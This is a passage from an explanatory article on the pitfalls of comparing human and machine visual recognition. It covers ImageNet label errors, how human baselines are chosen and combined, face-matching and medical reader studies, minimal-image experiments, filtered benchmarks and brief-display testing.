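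*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) describes the most thorough attempt so far, a new set of labels called ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects in all 50,000 validation photographs and revised the category definitions as problems came up. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper" until the annotators traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", an American snake that looks almost identical.

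| Who checked | What counted as an error | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues, 1,500 test images | Label wrong | 0.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, online workers | Label not confirmed as the single right answer | at least 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, with expert review | The same | nearly 20% |
| Volkov and colleagues, all 50,000 validation images | Label not among the correct ones | about 12% |

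These figures conflict less than they seem to. The 20% includes photographs where the official label is correct but another label is too. The experts' figures imply that they rejected the official label for only about 9%. ReImageNet's 12% combines the 8.3% of photographs for which the annotators chose other labels with a further 3.8% that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. There may also be no exact number of correct labels for a photograph. Volkov and colleagues found several correct labels for 33.3% of photographs, compared with 18.2% in Shankar's study. They started by labelling everything they could find, but switched to objects a viewer notices straight away because the labels had come to depend on how hard each annotator looked.

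The 0.3% figure is harder to reconcile with the rest. The organisers asked whether each picture contained the labelled object, the same question that had led to a feather boa being accepted as a quill.

All the later checks used validation images, because the organisers keep the test labels private. But the organisers split one collection at random into validation and test sets, so the test labels are probably about as bad. The 2015 top-5 error of 4.94% means that the networks failed to match the given label on only 4.94% of the test photographs. If 12% of the test labels are wrong, the networks must have matched the wrong label on more than half of the mislabelled photographs. The same holds for A1. Having five guesses makes this easier, since anyone who lists both snakes will match whichever name the organisers chose.

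### How wrong labels can reverse a result

Many of the mistakes in the labels follow a pattern, and a network trained on more than a million ImageNet labels can learn it. Random mistakes, by contrast, would lower human and network scores by similar amounts.

Beyer and colleagues examined photographs of desktop computers, most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so several labels are correct. Someone who picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label 29.9% of the time, but two leading networks matched it 71.1% of the time. The networks had learned which correct label the organisers were likely to have chosen, which a person without that training has no way to know.

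Networks can also repeat labels that are false. EVA-02, the highest-scoring network in ReImageNet's tests, matched the old label on about 43,940 photographs, but at most 42,570 of those labels could have been correct. It must therefore have repeated at least 1,370 (33%) of the 4,150 wrong labels on photographs that did contain a listed object. It answered correctly on about 34% of those 4,150 photographs.

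This can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, a person and a network each give one answer for each of 100 photographs, 12 of which have the wrong official label.

| Number of answers | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Match the official label, where it is right (88 photographs) | 84 | 82 |
| Match the official label, where it is wrong (12 photographs) | 1 | 5 |
| Name the object really shown in those 12 | 10 | 6 |
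| **Official score** | **85** | **87** |
| **Corrected score** | **94** | **88** |

The network scores two points higher than the person on the official labels and six points lower on the corrected ones. The person is better at recognising objects in both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled photographs. But the network's answers match four more of the wrong labels than the person's do, which outweighs the person's lead of two on the correctly labelled photographs. If the set had contained only three or four wrong labels, the person would probably have had the higher official score.

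Northcutt and colleagues saw such a reversal when they compared 34 networks on the photographs whose labels they could correct. The large network NASNet fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Across the whole validation set, however, the corrections left the ranking essentially unchanged, because the correctable photographs made up only 2.9% of those they scored. If the share had been 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50. Wrong labels can easily reverse a lead of 0.16 points but are unlikely to reverse one of ten points.

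### New labels and a new order

ReImageNet also shows how current kinds of network score when both the labels and the scoring rule change. Volkov and colleagues scored ten of them on the photographs that contain at least one listed object, first by the old labels and then by the new ones, with any correct label accepted. The right-hand column covers 2,763 photographs whose single correct label differs from their old one.

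| Accuracy (%) | Old labels | New labels | Change | Where the old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 | 35.58 |
| EffNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 | 36.74 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49 | 87.69 | +1.20 | 35.87 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82 | 88.43 | +2.61 | 42.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 | 46.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 | 45.71 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48 | 74.87 | +5.39 | 45.93 |

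The top three rows are supervised networks, which learned to classify images from ImageNet's own training labels and gained at most 1.2 points. The vision-language models GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 gained between 5 and 6 points. SigLIP2, which learned by matching pictures with text from the web, had a gain between those of the two groups. It moved from behind EffNetV2 and DINOv3 under the old labels to ahead of both under the new ones.

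With the new labels, the vision-language models are still last overall, by more than ten points. One of them, GPT-5.4, leads only on the photographs whose old labels were wrong, where EVA-02 comes last. Volkov and colleagues conclude that networks which depend less on ImageNet's training labels are more sensitive to the quality of the test labels. This may be because, as with the desktop computers, supervised networks gain points by learning the organisers' labelling habits and lose those points when the test labels no longer follow them.

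People probably resemble the vision-language models in this respect, since even A1 had practised on only 500 photographs. If so, the old labels have understated human accuracy too, and by more than they did for the supervised networks that people were compared with. Volkov and colleagues did not measure human accuracy, so this remains a guess. A tester could easily check it by scoring old human answers to the validation photographs against the new labels.

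The gains should be treated with caution because the annotators could see labels and boxes suggested by other models, including vision-language models in the later rounds. Volkov and colleagues admit that these suggestions may have influenced the annotators. In an earlier trial on difficult photographs, annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases where it disagreed with theirs. Some of those changes were surely improvements, but a model may also score higher when similar models helped write the answers.

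Accepting any correct label also makes the test easier, especially for crowded pictures. Volkov and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version on 38,628 cropped images that each contained exactly one labelled object. EVA-02 fell to 77.81% and lost first place to a larger version of SigLIP2, which scored 78.87%. This change in ranking isn't purely an effect of scoring, because cropping also removes some of the surroundings that a network may use.

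Several newer collections of photographs and drawings use ImageNet's categories and have inherited the problem. Volkov and colleagues estimate that ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,889 sketches, contains at least 2,861 wrong labels. The estimate assumes that when two models agree, they are wrong about as often on sketches as on photographs, which may well be false. Even so, a tester who switches to a newer set can't assume its labels are correct.

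### Whose mistakes get a second look

Nobody can list every correct answer in advance, and better networks keep giving answers that no one has considered. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes made by a large vision transformer that had scored 96.3% on Shankar's lists of correct labels. One was the answer "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers worked out the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found that the network was right.

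Reviewers decided that 298 of the 676 answers marked wrong were not clear mistakes, because the answer was correct or debatable or the official label was at fault. After this review, the network's accuracy rose to 97.9%. The old labels had made its error rate look almost twice as high as it was. About 41% of the other 378 answers, or some 150, were still errors that a person who knew the categories would find obviously wrong, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

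Comparing the network's 97.9% with the 97.3% of Shankar's best labeller is fair only if the labeller's apparent mistakes were reviewed in the same way as the network's. Reviewing only one side's apparent mistakes can hardly lower that side's score, and it leaves the other side's correct but unlisted answers marked as wrong. It also misses answers that were marked correct because they match a false label.

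Shankar and colleagues first listed only labels that some network had produced, so a person would have lost the point for a correct answer that wasn't on the list. After the test, they reviewed the human answers too, mixed with answers from networks, without letting the labellers look up their own. They added labels to 531 of the 2,000 photographs. The reviewers were the same five people who had taken the test, so they may still have recognised their own reasoning. A stronger design would give experts who hadn't taken part the disputed answers from both humans and networks, without showing the source of each.

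## Choosing the people behind the human score

In the 2020 ImageNet test, three of the five trained people beat the best network and two lost to it, so testing only one of them could have produced a win for either side. To produce a human baseline, a tester has to decide how many people to test, how much skill and practice they should have, how to keep them trying, and how to combine their scores into a single number. The method of combining scores can by itself change whether the humans or the network come out ahead.

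### The average, the best and the vote

Imagine that five people and a network each say whether ten photographs show a cat or a dog.

| | Photographs missed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 | 80% |
| Ben | 3, 4, 5 | 70% |
| Carla | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 60% |
| Dev | 2, 3, 6, 9 | 60% |
| Emma | 4, 7, 9, 10 | 60% |
| Average person | | 66% |
| Majority vote | none | 100% |
| Network | 5, 8, 10 | 70% |

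The network scores 4 points above the average person, 10 below Ana and 30 below the majority vote. The majority vote is right on every photograph because no more than two of the five people got any one photograph wrong. If all five had made their mistakes on the same photographs, voting would have helped much less.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 960 two-choice questions about pictures to people recruited online and to 20 vision-language models. People who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked averaged 81.0%, and six models did better. The published counts imply that a majority vote of four to nine people would score 89% to 93%, with ties counted as correct. The most accurate model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, missed about 62 questions. The majority answered 28 of those correctly and missed the other 34. It also missed between 32 and 71 questions that Gemini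 got right, for a total of 66 to 105 misses. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, scored 88%, which is seven points better than the average person but probably no better than the majority vote.

People's average score is suitable for claims about typical people, and their combined vote is suitable for tasks that panels normally do. But a vote combines several attempts, so it is best compared with the combined output of several networks. The 2015 ImageNet claim relied on the opposite mismatch, comparing six combined networks with one annotator.

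A claim that no person can match the machine calls for comparing the machine with the best individual. But any top score is partly luck. If 20 people all had a true accuracy of 80% and answered 50 questions each, chance alone would lift the highest score to about 90%. A tester can avoid this by using half of the questions to find the best person and the other half to score them.

### Skill and effort

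The claim being tested also determines whom to recruit. A network that might replace forensic experts should be compared with those experts. The test should also include untrained people if a court is deciding whether an expert can tell jurors anything they couldn't see for themselves.

Participants need to make an effort. If one in ten guesses at random on two-choice questions and the rest score 90%, the average falls to 86%, and a network that scores 88% seems to beat people. Kang and colleagues paid $14 an hour and put an attention check in each of the eight blocks of questions. Of the 100 people in the main online analysis, 84 passed every check and nobody failed more than two. In a follow-up experiment, the team dropped one person who typically answered in 0.1 seconds; everyone else's typical time was at least 1.8 seconds.

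Exclusion rules can also bias a baseline upwards. Dropping people because they scored badly raises the average, so a tester should choose the grounds for exclusion before seeing any scores. Time limits can exclude careful people as well as distracted ones. Kang and colleagues rejected 33 of the 153 people who started because they took more than 140 minutes, and some of the 33 may have been careful.

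### Matching faces

Face matching means judging whether two photographs show the same person. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average observer commonly gets 10–30% of these judgements wrong with strangers' faces, while some people are nearly perfect and others barely do better than guessing.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested four networks and five groups of people on 20 difficult pairs of faces. Forensic examiners compare faces slowly and rigorously, sometimes for use in court. Reviewers are also trained but work faster, often to give the police leads. Super-recognisers have a talent for faces but no formal training. Fingerprint examiners and students were the controls.

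People rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", and the networks gave each pair a similarity score. The team converted both into AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random pair of different people. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Network at a similar level |
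|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 | A2017b (0.96) |
| Face reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | A2017a (0.85) |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | A2017a (0.85) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | A2016 (0.76) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | A2015 (0.68) |

Any of the four networks could count as human-level, depending on which group of people sets the human score. Pooling all 184 people would not solve the problem, because every extra student the team recruited would lower the pooled score.

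The groups differed in more than skill. Students took the test in one session, while everyone else had three months and could use software tools. The fingerprint examiners also had forensic training, but none in faces. They scored 0.08 above the students and 0.17 below the face examiners. Time, tools and forensic habits may explain about a third of the gap between students and face examiners, if fingerprint examiners have no more natural talent for faces than students do.

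The best network scored only slightly higher than the median examiner. The test had 12 same-person pairs and 8 pairs of different people, so AUC is computed from 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons. The network got 92 of them right and the median examiner about 89, a difference that one badly judged pair could account for.

Individuals also varied widely. The best network beat 73% of the 100 face specialists, but 35% of the examiners beat it. When the team averaged the ratings of four examiners, the median AUC was a perfect 1.0, so a small panel of examiners did better than any network. Averaging the ratings of ten students gave only 0.88, which is lower than the score of a typical examiner working alone.

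The choice of pairs also affected the result. The team had picked pairs that were hard for people and for older algorithms, including eight from a set on which the older algorithms had always failed. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) used a different test, of 84 pairs, on the network that had only tied with the students. The network scored 0.947, better than most of the 73 people (27 of them examiners) who had taken that test, but those people had seen each pair for only 30 seconds.

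### Where faces stand now

Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025), in *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification*, used 20 pairs of faces in which one face wore a mask. Three of the six networks made no errors, and the median AUC was 0.98 for the networks, 0.95 for 39 professional teams, 0.88 for 61 examiners working alone and 0.65 for 84 untrained people.

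The networks' win is less clear than it looks, because the researchers chose the pairs that people in a pilot study found hardest and used no network in choosing them. That probably lowered the human scores, at least for untrained people. The networks' lead over the examiners was also not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only six networks. Getting all 20 pairs right is weak evidence that a network never errs, since one that errs on 14% of such pairs would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time.

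It is less clear how networks compare with the most gifted people. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* describes networks as at least equal to the best human performers. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, call the comparison with super-recognisers an open question, partly because researchers don't agree on who counts as one. They criticise the 2018 study for accepting people who had done well on any one of several tests.

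Examiners scored higher than super-recognisers in that study, but in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on one test and examiners 90%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though seven people are too few to show that the groups are equal. Ramon and Vowels tested 270 Berlin police officers, 68 of whom qualified as super-recognisers on laboratory tests. As a group, the 68 did better on all five tests made from real police material, but the laboratory tests were much less reliable at picking out the individual officers who would excel.

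The evidence indicates that good networks now match or beat a typical examiner working alone on still photographs. It doesn't show whether they beat the best people or a panel, because the tests are so short that some people and some networks get everything right. Roddel (2026) writes in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* that AI can match faces "as accurately as humans", without making clear which humans.

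People can also be useful when they score below the machine. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial face recognition programs had wrongly matched. The volunteers rejected 91.5% of these false matches at the loosest security setting and 79% at the strictest. They also failed to accept a third of the genuine pairs, although these were among the hardest that the programs had accepted. The programs reject no more than about 1% of genuine pairs at those settings. Untrained people would therefore be a poor replacement for such a program, but they can catch most of its false matches.

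Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that averaging a person's ratings with the network's generally helped if the person's AUC was no more than about 0.09 below the network's. For about a quarter of the 73 people, the averaged ratings did worse than the network's alone.

### Reading medical images

Comparisons with doctors are usually reader studies, in which doctors interpret stored images whose diagnoses the researchers already know. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (2019) reviewed 82 studies that compared networks with professionals. Only 14 tested both on the same sample and used images from outside the network's original data.

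| Pooled result of the 14 studies | Networks | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of diseased cases detected | 87.0% (83.0–90.2) | 86.4% (79.9–91.0) |
| Specificity: share of healthy cases cleared | 92.5% (85.1–96.4) | 90.5% (80.6–95.7) |

The 95% confidence intervals in brackets overlap almost completely. The analysis used only the most accurate result from each study, so it probably overstates the scores. Medical Xpress' *First systematic review and meta-analysis suggests AI may be as effective* (2019) reported the tie in its headline, while the reviewers listed the shortage of sound comparisons as a major finding. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes another review of such studies, most of which had an elevated risk of bias and did not follow reporting standards.

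Studies still vary widely in the number and type of doctors they use. A 2025 review of 56 cancer studies, *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, found that most compared the network with clinicians. The average was 12 clinicians per network, with a range of one to 109. Of the 499 professionals, 204 were endoscopists and 71 were general physicians. An average score across such a mixed group would be as hard to interpret as a pooled score for examiners and students.

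Expertise also affects how much people benefit from AI assistance. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports that AI help in diagnosing skin cancer improved generalists' accuracy more than specialists'. A hospital full of specialists may therefore gain little from a network that would be valuable in a village surgery.

Doctors in a clinic can normally consult the patient's history and earlier scans. If a spot on a lung scan worries a doctor, for example, a scan from five years ago may show that the spot hasn't grown. Doctors don't have this information in a reader study that shows them a single image. If the network doesn't have it either, the comparison is a fair but narrow test of reading one image. It becomes unfair if the network receives information that the doctors don't, or if the researchers conclude that the network would outperform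 doctors in the clinic.

Withholding the same information from both sides can still disadvantage one more than the other, as when a doctor loses part of a familiar method but a network built for single images loses nothing. Phillips and colleagues made a similar point in 2018 about an earlier test that gave forensic examiners 30 seconds per pair of face images. Because real cases take days or weeks, Phillips and colleagues treated the examiners' scores as a lower limit. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that even under those conditions examiners beat the computers of the time, and that averaging all the examiners' judgments gave a near-perfect score of 0.997.

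Researchers can test doctors twice, once with the image alone and once with the full patient record, to measure how much the missing information lowers their scores. If the network outperforms doctors only when they see the image alone, it reads images well but isn't yet a substitute for them.

### Uncertainty about people and about images

A human score would have come out differently with other people or other images. The two sources of uncertainty shrink separately:

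standard error² ≈ (spread between people)² / number of people + (spread between images)² / number of images

Take a test on which people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Images vary more: the share of people who get an image right has a standard deviation of 25 points. Ignoring the randomness of single answers, the formula gives these results:

| People | Images | Standard error of the human average |
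|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 200 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 200 | 2.3 points |

Adding 990 people to a test of 20 images barely helps. The main weakness of the face studies is that they recruited many experts but used only 20 pairs. A confidence interval calculated over people alone would look narrow, but it wouldn't show how the result might change with a different 20 pairs.

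Kang and colleagues calculated both intervals for their human average of 81.0%. For each of 1,000 new averages, they drew 100 people at random from their 100 participants, allowing repeats. The middle 95% of these averages ran from 79.4% to 82.5%. Drawing questions instead of people gave a range of 79.6% to 82.4%. Combining the two sources of uncertainty with the formula above gives about two percentage points either way.

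A comparison needs a confidence interval for the gap between the network's score and the people's score. If both were tested on the same images, each random draw of images should be used to calculate both scores, because an image that is hard for everyone lowers both without changing the gap. An interval over images is unnecessary only if the claim is limited to the images tested.

None of these intervals measures how much individuals differ. With enough people, the average can be precise to a fraction of a point even when half of them score above the network, so it also helps to report the network's rank among the people. The best network of 2018 scored as well as a student at the 98th percentile, but a third of the examiners outscored it.

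### What published baselines leave out

Readers often can't check how the people behind a human score were chosen. Kang and colleagues went through the 101 reports behind the tests in VLMEvalKit, a widely used collection for vision-language models. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave one without the number of people. Only 21, about one in five, gave both. Kang and colleagues note that nobody can now reconstruct the human studies with missing details, but that the gaps don't prove the studies were careless.

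The same problem occurs in language tests. Cowley and colleagues examined a claim that language models had surpassed people on a test called SuperGLUE. They found that the sources for the human scores lacked basic details, such as how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, or how much they varied.

One remedy is a checklist such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models know about chemistry and biology. Its items on human baselines would suit image tests just as well. They cover the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, statistics on their performance, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the machine's. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*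 (2025) compared three leading developers' reports with the whole standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

Even with a checklist, readers get only the summary the researchers preferred. If researchers publish every participant's answer to every image, readers can calculate the average, the best score, the vote and both intervals themselves. Kang and colleagues have promised to release all 35,136 of their human trials in this form.

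## Matching the images and the viewing conditions

The masked-face test used the pairs that people found hardest, which probably lowered the human scores. Choosing images based on what either people or machines got right or wrong can also produce a difference that looks like a discovery about how people or machines see.

### Cropping a picture until people fail

*Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016) reports the shrinking-picture experiment that Funke and colleagues later challenged. Ullman's team used ten pictures, including an eagle, a ship and a pair of glasses, and worked in steps:

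1. They showed the whole picture to a group of people.
2. If at least half of the group named the object, they made several smaller versions by cropping 20% from the picture, keeping a different corner each time, or by lowering its resolution by 20%.
3. They showed people each smaller version, and shrank it again if at least half still named the object.
4. They stopped at a version that at least half recognised when fewer than half recognised any of the versions made from it.

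The version where the search stops is a minimal image. The recognition gap is the share of people who recognise the minimal image minus the share who recognise a version one step smaller. If 90% name the object in the minimal image and 20% name it in the smaller version, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine vision programs.

The method almost guaranteed a large gap for people, because the search stopped only where their success fell below half. Funke and colleagues learned from Ullman's team that the average covered only minimal images that more than 65% of people recognised and smaller versions that fewer than 20% recognised, so every pair included had a human gap of more than 0.45. The existence of such abrupt falls is a real finding about people, but the selection raised the average gap considerably. The programs' results were not selected in this way.

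To treat humans and networks alike, Funke and colleagues ran the search on the patch-based network from their line-drawing test. At each step they kept the crop with the highest softmax probability for the correct category, and they stopped when that probability was below 0.5 for every smaller version. This search produced the average gap of 0.99 on Ullman's pictures. For the picture of the glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

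### Whether 0.99 can stand beside 0.71

To calculate the gap, Ullman's team subtracted the recognition rate for the worst-recognised smaller version from the rate for the minimal image, while Funke's team subtracted the rate for the best-recognised one. Suppose 90% of people recognise a minimal image, and 45%, 30% and 10% recognise the three smaller versions made from it. The gap is 0.80 by Ullman's definition and 0.45 by Funke's. This difference doesn't weaken the result, because Ullman's definition never gives a smaller gap than Funke's, so using it could only have raised the network's 0.99.

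The more serious problem is comparing one network's confidence with a share of people. Networks often put nearly all of their softmax probability on one category, so a single network can jump from almost 1 to almost 0. A single person also goes from recognising the object to not recognising it, but different people may do so at different crops, and averaging them smooths the fall. If ten networks each drop from 1 to 0 in a single step, three at one step, four at the next and three at the one after, the share of networks that are right goes from 1 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The largest fall in that share is 0.4, although every network has a gap of 1.

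So the figures can't show that networks fail more abruptly than people do. To test this, one would have to run the search on many separately trained networks and count how many were right at each step. A gap of 0.71 that remains after averaging over people also suggests that different people rely on largely the same details, and nothing in Funke's experiment contradicts that.

The 0.99 also comes from very few pictures. One of Ullman's ten, an eye, matched no ImageNet category, and the network recognised only three of the other nine confidently enough to begin the search. In a second set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, about 60% qualified for the search. The gap was again large, and it stayed similar when the team changed how it grouped the correct categories and when it allowed many more possible crops.

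Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, reached a similar result with a different method. They trained 16 networks, each limited to square patches of one size, from 32 pixels wide down to 2. Each network had to find the most informative patch in a small grey picture and classify the picture from that patch. For 3,492 of 5,000 pictures, confidence in the correct category fell by more than 0.5 between one patch size and the next. If confidence had fallen evenly from 1 to the chance level of 0.1, each of the 15 steps would have lowered it by only 0.06. Because each patch size had its own network, differences between the networks may account for some of the fall, but they are unlikely to explain drops this large in 70% of pictures.

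### What the matched test leaves standing

Machines therefore have a recognition gap, but they may not recognise objects from the same details as people. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) ran Ullman's comparison in reverse. They found crops that a network classified correctly but misclassified when they were made two pixels narrower and shorter. They showed 40 of these crops to one group of 20 people and the slightly smaller versions to another. The two groups' success rates differed by 14.5% on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56%.

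This is nearly the reverse of the 2016 result. By the same reasoning, people would lack features critical for recognition, a conclusion that Funke and colleagues call obviously overreaching. If the crops are chosen by where one side fails, whether people or networks, that side will show the sharper fall in recognition.

Some differences remain after allowing for this. On six of Ullman's pictures, Srivastava and colleagues found an average of 13.4 minimal images for networks and 5.3 for people, and the two sets overlapped by less than 6%. People's minimal images centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while the networks' often contained mostly background. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because a computer checked every possible square for the network but Ullman's team could test people on only some of the crops. This mismatch in testing doesn't explain the difference in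 location as easily.

Firestone regards the need for different crops as a fairly minor difference, like a child's preference for stickers over money. That is reasonable if the question is whether both sides have a recognition gap, but less convincing for someone who has to rely on the network. People's minimal images show very little of the object, whereas the networks sometimes changed their answer when a crop covering most of the photograph was trimmed by two pixels.

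### Tests made of questions that people can answer

Many tests of vision-language models contain only questions that people have already answered correctly. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, describe a recent example with 2,876 questions about pictures, covering tasks such as counting objects, following lines and reading text. A question had to pass five checks, which the team calls gates:

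1. *Clarity.* Independent annotators understand the question in the same way.
2. *One answer.* Only one answer is correct.
3. *Visual evidence.* The picture alone justifies the answer.
4. *Human solvability.* Three ordinary adults, working separately, all give the correct answer within 60 seconds.
5. *No shortcut.* The wording doesn't give the answer away to someone who can't see the picture.

The team then removed questions that were too easy for models. GPT-6-Astra, the best of the eight models tested, solved 65.6% of the rest. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

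Su and colleagues don't publish an overall human score, and it would be a mistake to assume, as many readers will, that it is 100% and that people therefore lead by 34 points. To see why, suppose that people and a model each answer 80% of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and that people's success on a question is independent of the model's.

| Stage | Questions left | People correct | Model correct |
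|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Keep only those that people solved | 800 | 800 (100%) | 640 (80%) |
| Remove half of those that the model solved | 480 | 480 (100%) | 320 (67%) |

Two equally good observers end up 33 points apart. If the tester had kept only the questions the model solved and removed some that people found easy, the model would have won by the same margin. The effect is probably smaller in real tests, because some questions are hard for everyone, but it works in the same direction.

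Part of the 100% is also luck. Suppose that 95% of people can solve each of 500 candidate questions, and 60% can solve each of another 500. A typical person would then score 77.5% on the whole set. All three reviewers would solve about 429 of the easier questions and 108 of the harder ones. A new group of people would score about 88% on those 537 questions, which is more than 10 points above their score on the full set but 12 points below the perfect score of the reviewers who chose the questions.

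The selection of questions makes the model look worse, but the scoring rule makes it look better. The rule counts a question as solved if any of the model's three attempts is right, whereas the reviewers all had to be right. A model with a 30% chance of success on every attempt would score about 66%. GPT-6-Astra's average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 22% to 65.6%. It isn't clear from the published figures which effect is larger.

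One sample question also casts some doubt on how strictly the team applied the time limit. The task is to count the rings in a picture that have exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the answer is 106. A person would have to find almost two matching rings per second to finish in 60 seconds, although the rules call for removing or simplifying questions that need extensive counting by hand.

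A filtered test is still good evidence that particular weaknesses exist. In one HumanSightBench picture, a speech bubble contains the nonsense word "cirto". Four leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in every attempt, giving a word that suited the bubble instead of the letters in it. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models got the same 461 questions wrong on all three attempts. Developers can use such failures to decide what to work on and to check whether a new model has improved.

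Even ranking the models requires some caution, because Su and colleagues don't say which models they used to remove the easy questions. If one of the eight was used, questions it could answer were removed, while some that suited its rivals may have remained. The team treats the scores as a description of the remaining questions, not as an estimate of how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

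To measure the gap between humans and models, a tester should draw images at random from the kind of material the claim covers, before the humans or the models have seen them. The tester can remove unclear questions if the people judging clarity don't know who answered correctly. If the test has to be hard, the tester can build one set from images that people got wrong and another from images that models got wrong, then score new people and new models on both.

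### Why people get only a glimpse

The HumanSightBench reviewers could zoom in on a picture and study it for up to a minute. Vision scientists often show people an image for only 50 to 200 milliseconds and follow it with a mask. They do this to study what Wichmann and Geirhos call core object recognition, the fast and seemingly effortless ability to see that something is a cat, a car or a house. Finding one's own bike in a crowded rack is a different ability and usually takes longer.

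The short display is meant to limit people to the first sweep of visual processing, which resembles a network that passes an image through its layers once. In this sweep, signals travel from the eye to the first visual area at the back of the head and then through further areas that respond to increasingly complex features. With more time, later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and the eyes move to inspect other parts of the picture. A short display ends before the eyes can move, and the mask gives the early areas something new to process, which should disrupt any continuing processing of the image there.

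Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight people and three networks on pictures of animals with added noise or blur. The people saw each picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose among eight categories. They scored 99.3% on clear pictures, so that was enough time to recognize those. On distorted pictures, they did far better than networks trained only on clear ones. Networks that had also trained on distorted pictures came close to people at most distortion levels, but people still did better at the strongest.

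Dodge and Karam followed each picture with a plain screen and a small marker instead of a mask, so people's brains could keep working on the picture after it disappeared. Their experiment therefore doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the human visual system handles a first impression more efficiently than networks do.

The order of the pictures may also have helped people at the middle levels. Each picture appeared first at its strongest distortion. If a person answered wrongly, it came back later with less distortion, and if they answered correctly, they were also credited at every weaker level. Someone who guessed afresh each time would be right 12.5% of the time at the strongest level, but would have credit for 33% of the pictures by the third level. A network that gave the same answer each time would stay at 12.5%, and the networks trained on clear pictures did tend to repeat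 one answer under heavy distortion. The order can't explain why people did better at the strongest level, where everyone had only one attempt.

### What a short display fails to control

Even with a mask, people can continue processing an image after it disappears. In the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, people had 1.5 seconds after the mask to choose an answer. A mask may interrupt the early visual areas while later ones continue processing the signals they have already received.

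People also have expectations about the image, since they know the list of categories before it appears. *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* cites many studies in which recognition depended on an interaction between signals from the eye and higher mental processes. The Weizmann Institute's *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, a page about Ullman's project, proposes that recognition has two stages. The first quickly produces some candidate objects with limited accuracy, and each candidate then triggers a more detailed check of the image. If that is right, a test that shows images only briefly may measure mainly the first stage, and its results would not show the limit of human recognition.

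One pass through a network also may not correspond to one sweep through the brain. Funke and colleagues point out that any network with feedback loops that runs for a limited time can be rewritten as a longer network without loops. ResNet-152 has 152 layers, so its single pass could include work that the brain does in several rounds. A tester who stops people after the first round may therefore be denying them processing that the network gets to do.

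These objections matter most when the network wins. In Funke's line-drawing test, the network outscored people, but people saw each drawing for only 100 milliseconds and had to answer within 1.2 seconds. Their score is a fair measure of what they can do at a glance, but it doesn't show that they would still lose if they could trace the line with their eyes. When people win despite a short display, as they did on Dodge and Karam's most distorted pictures, the time limit can't explain why the network lost.

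### Some pictures need a longer look

A short display lowers human scores more for some pictures than for others. MIT News' *Image recognition accuracy* reports that models do well on current test sets, yet people still outperform them in real applications. Part of the reason for this mismatch is that testers have had no measure of image difficulty. In 2023, MIT's David Mayo and colleagues proposed one based on how long people have to see an image before they can name the object in it. By this measure, popular test sets consist mostly of images that people recognise after a very short look.

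The invented scores below show how the mix of images and the viewing time can together change a result. In this example, a hard image is one that most people can't recognise at a glance.

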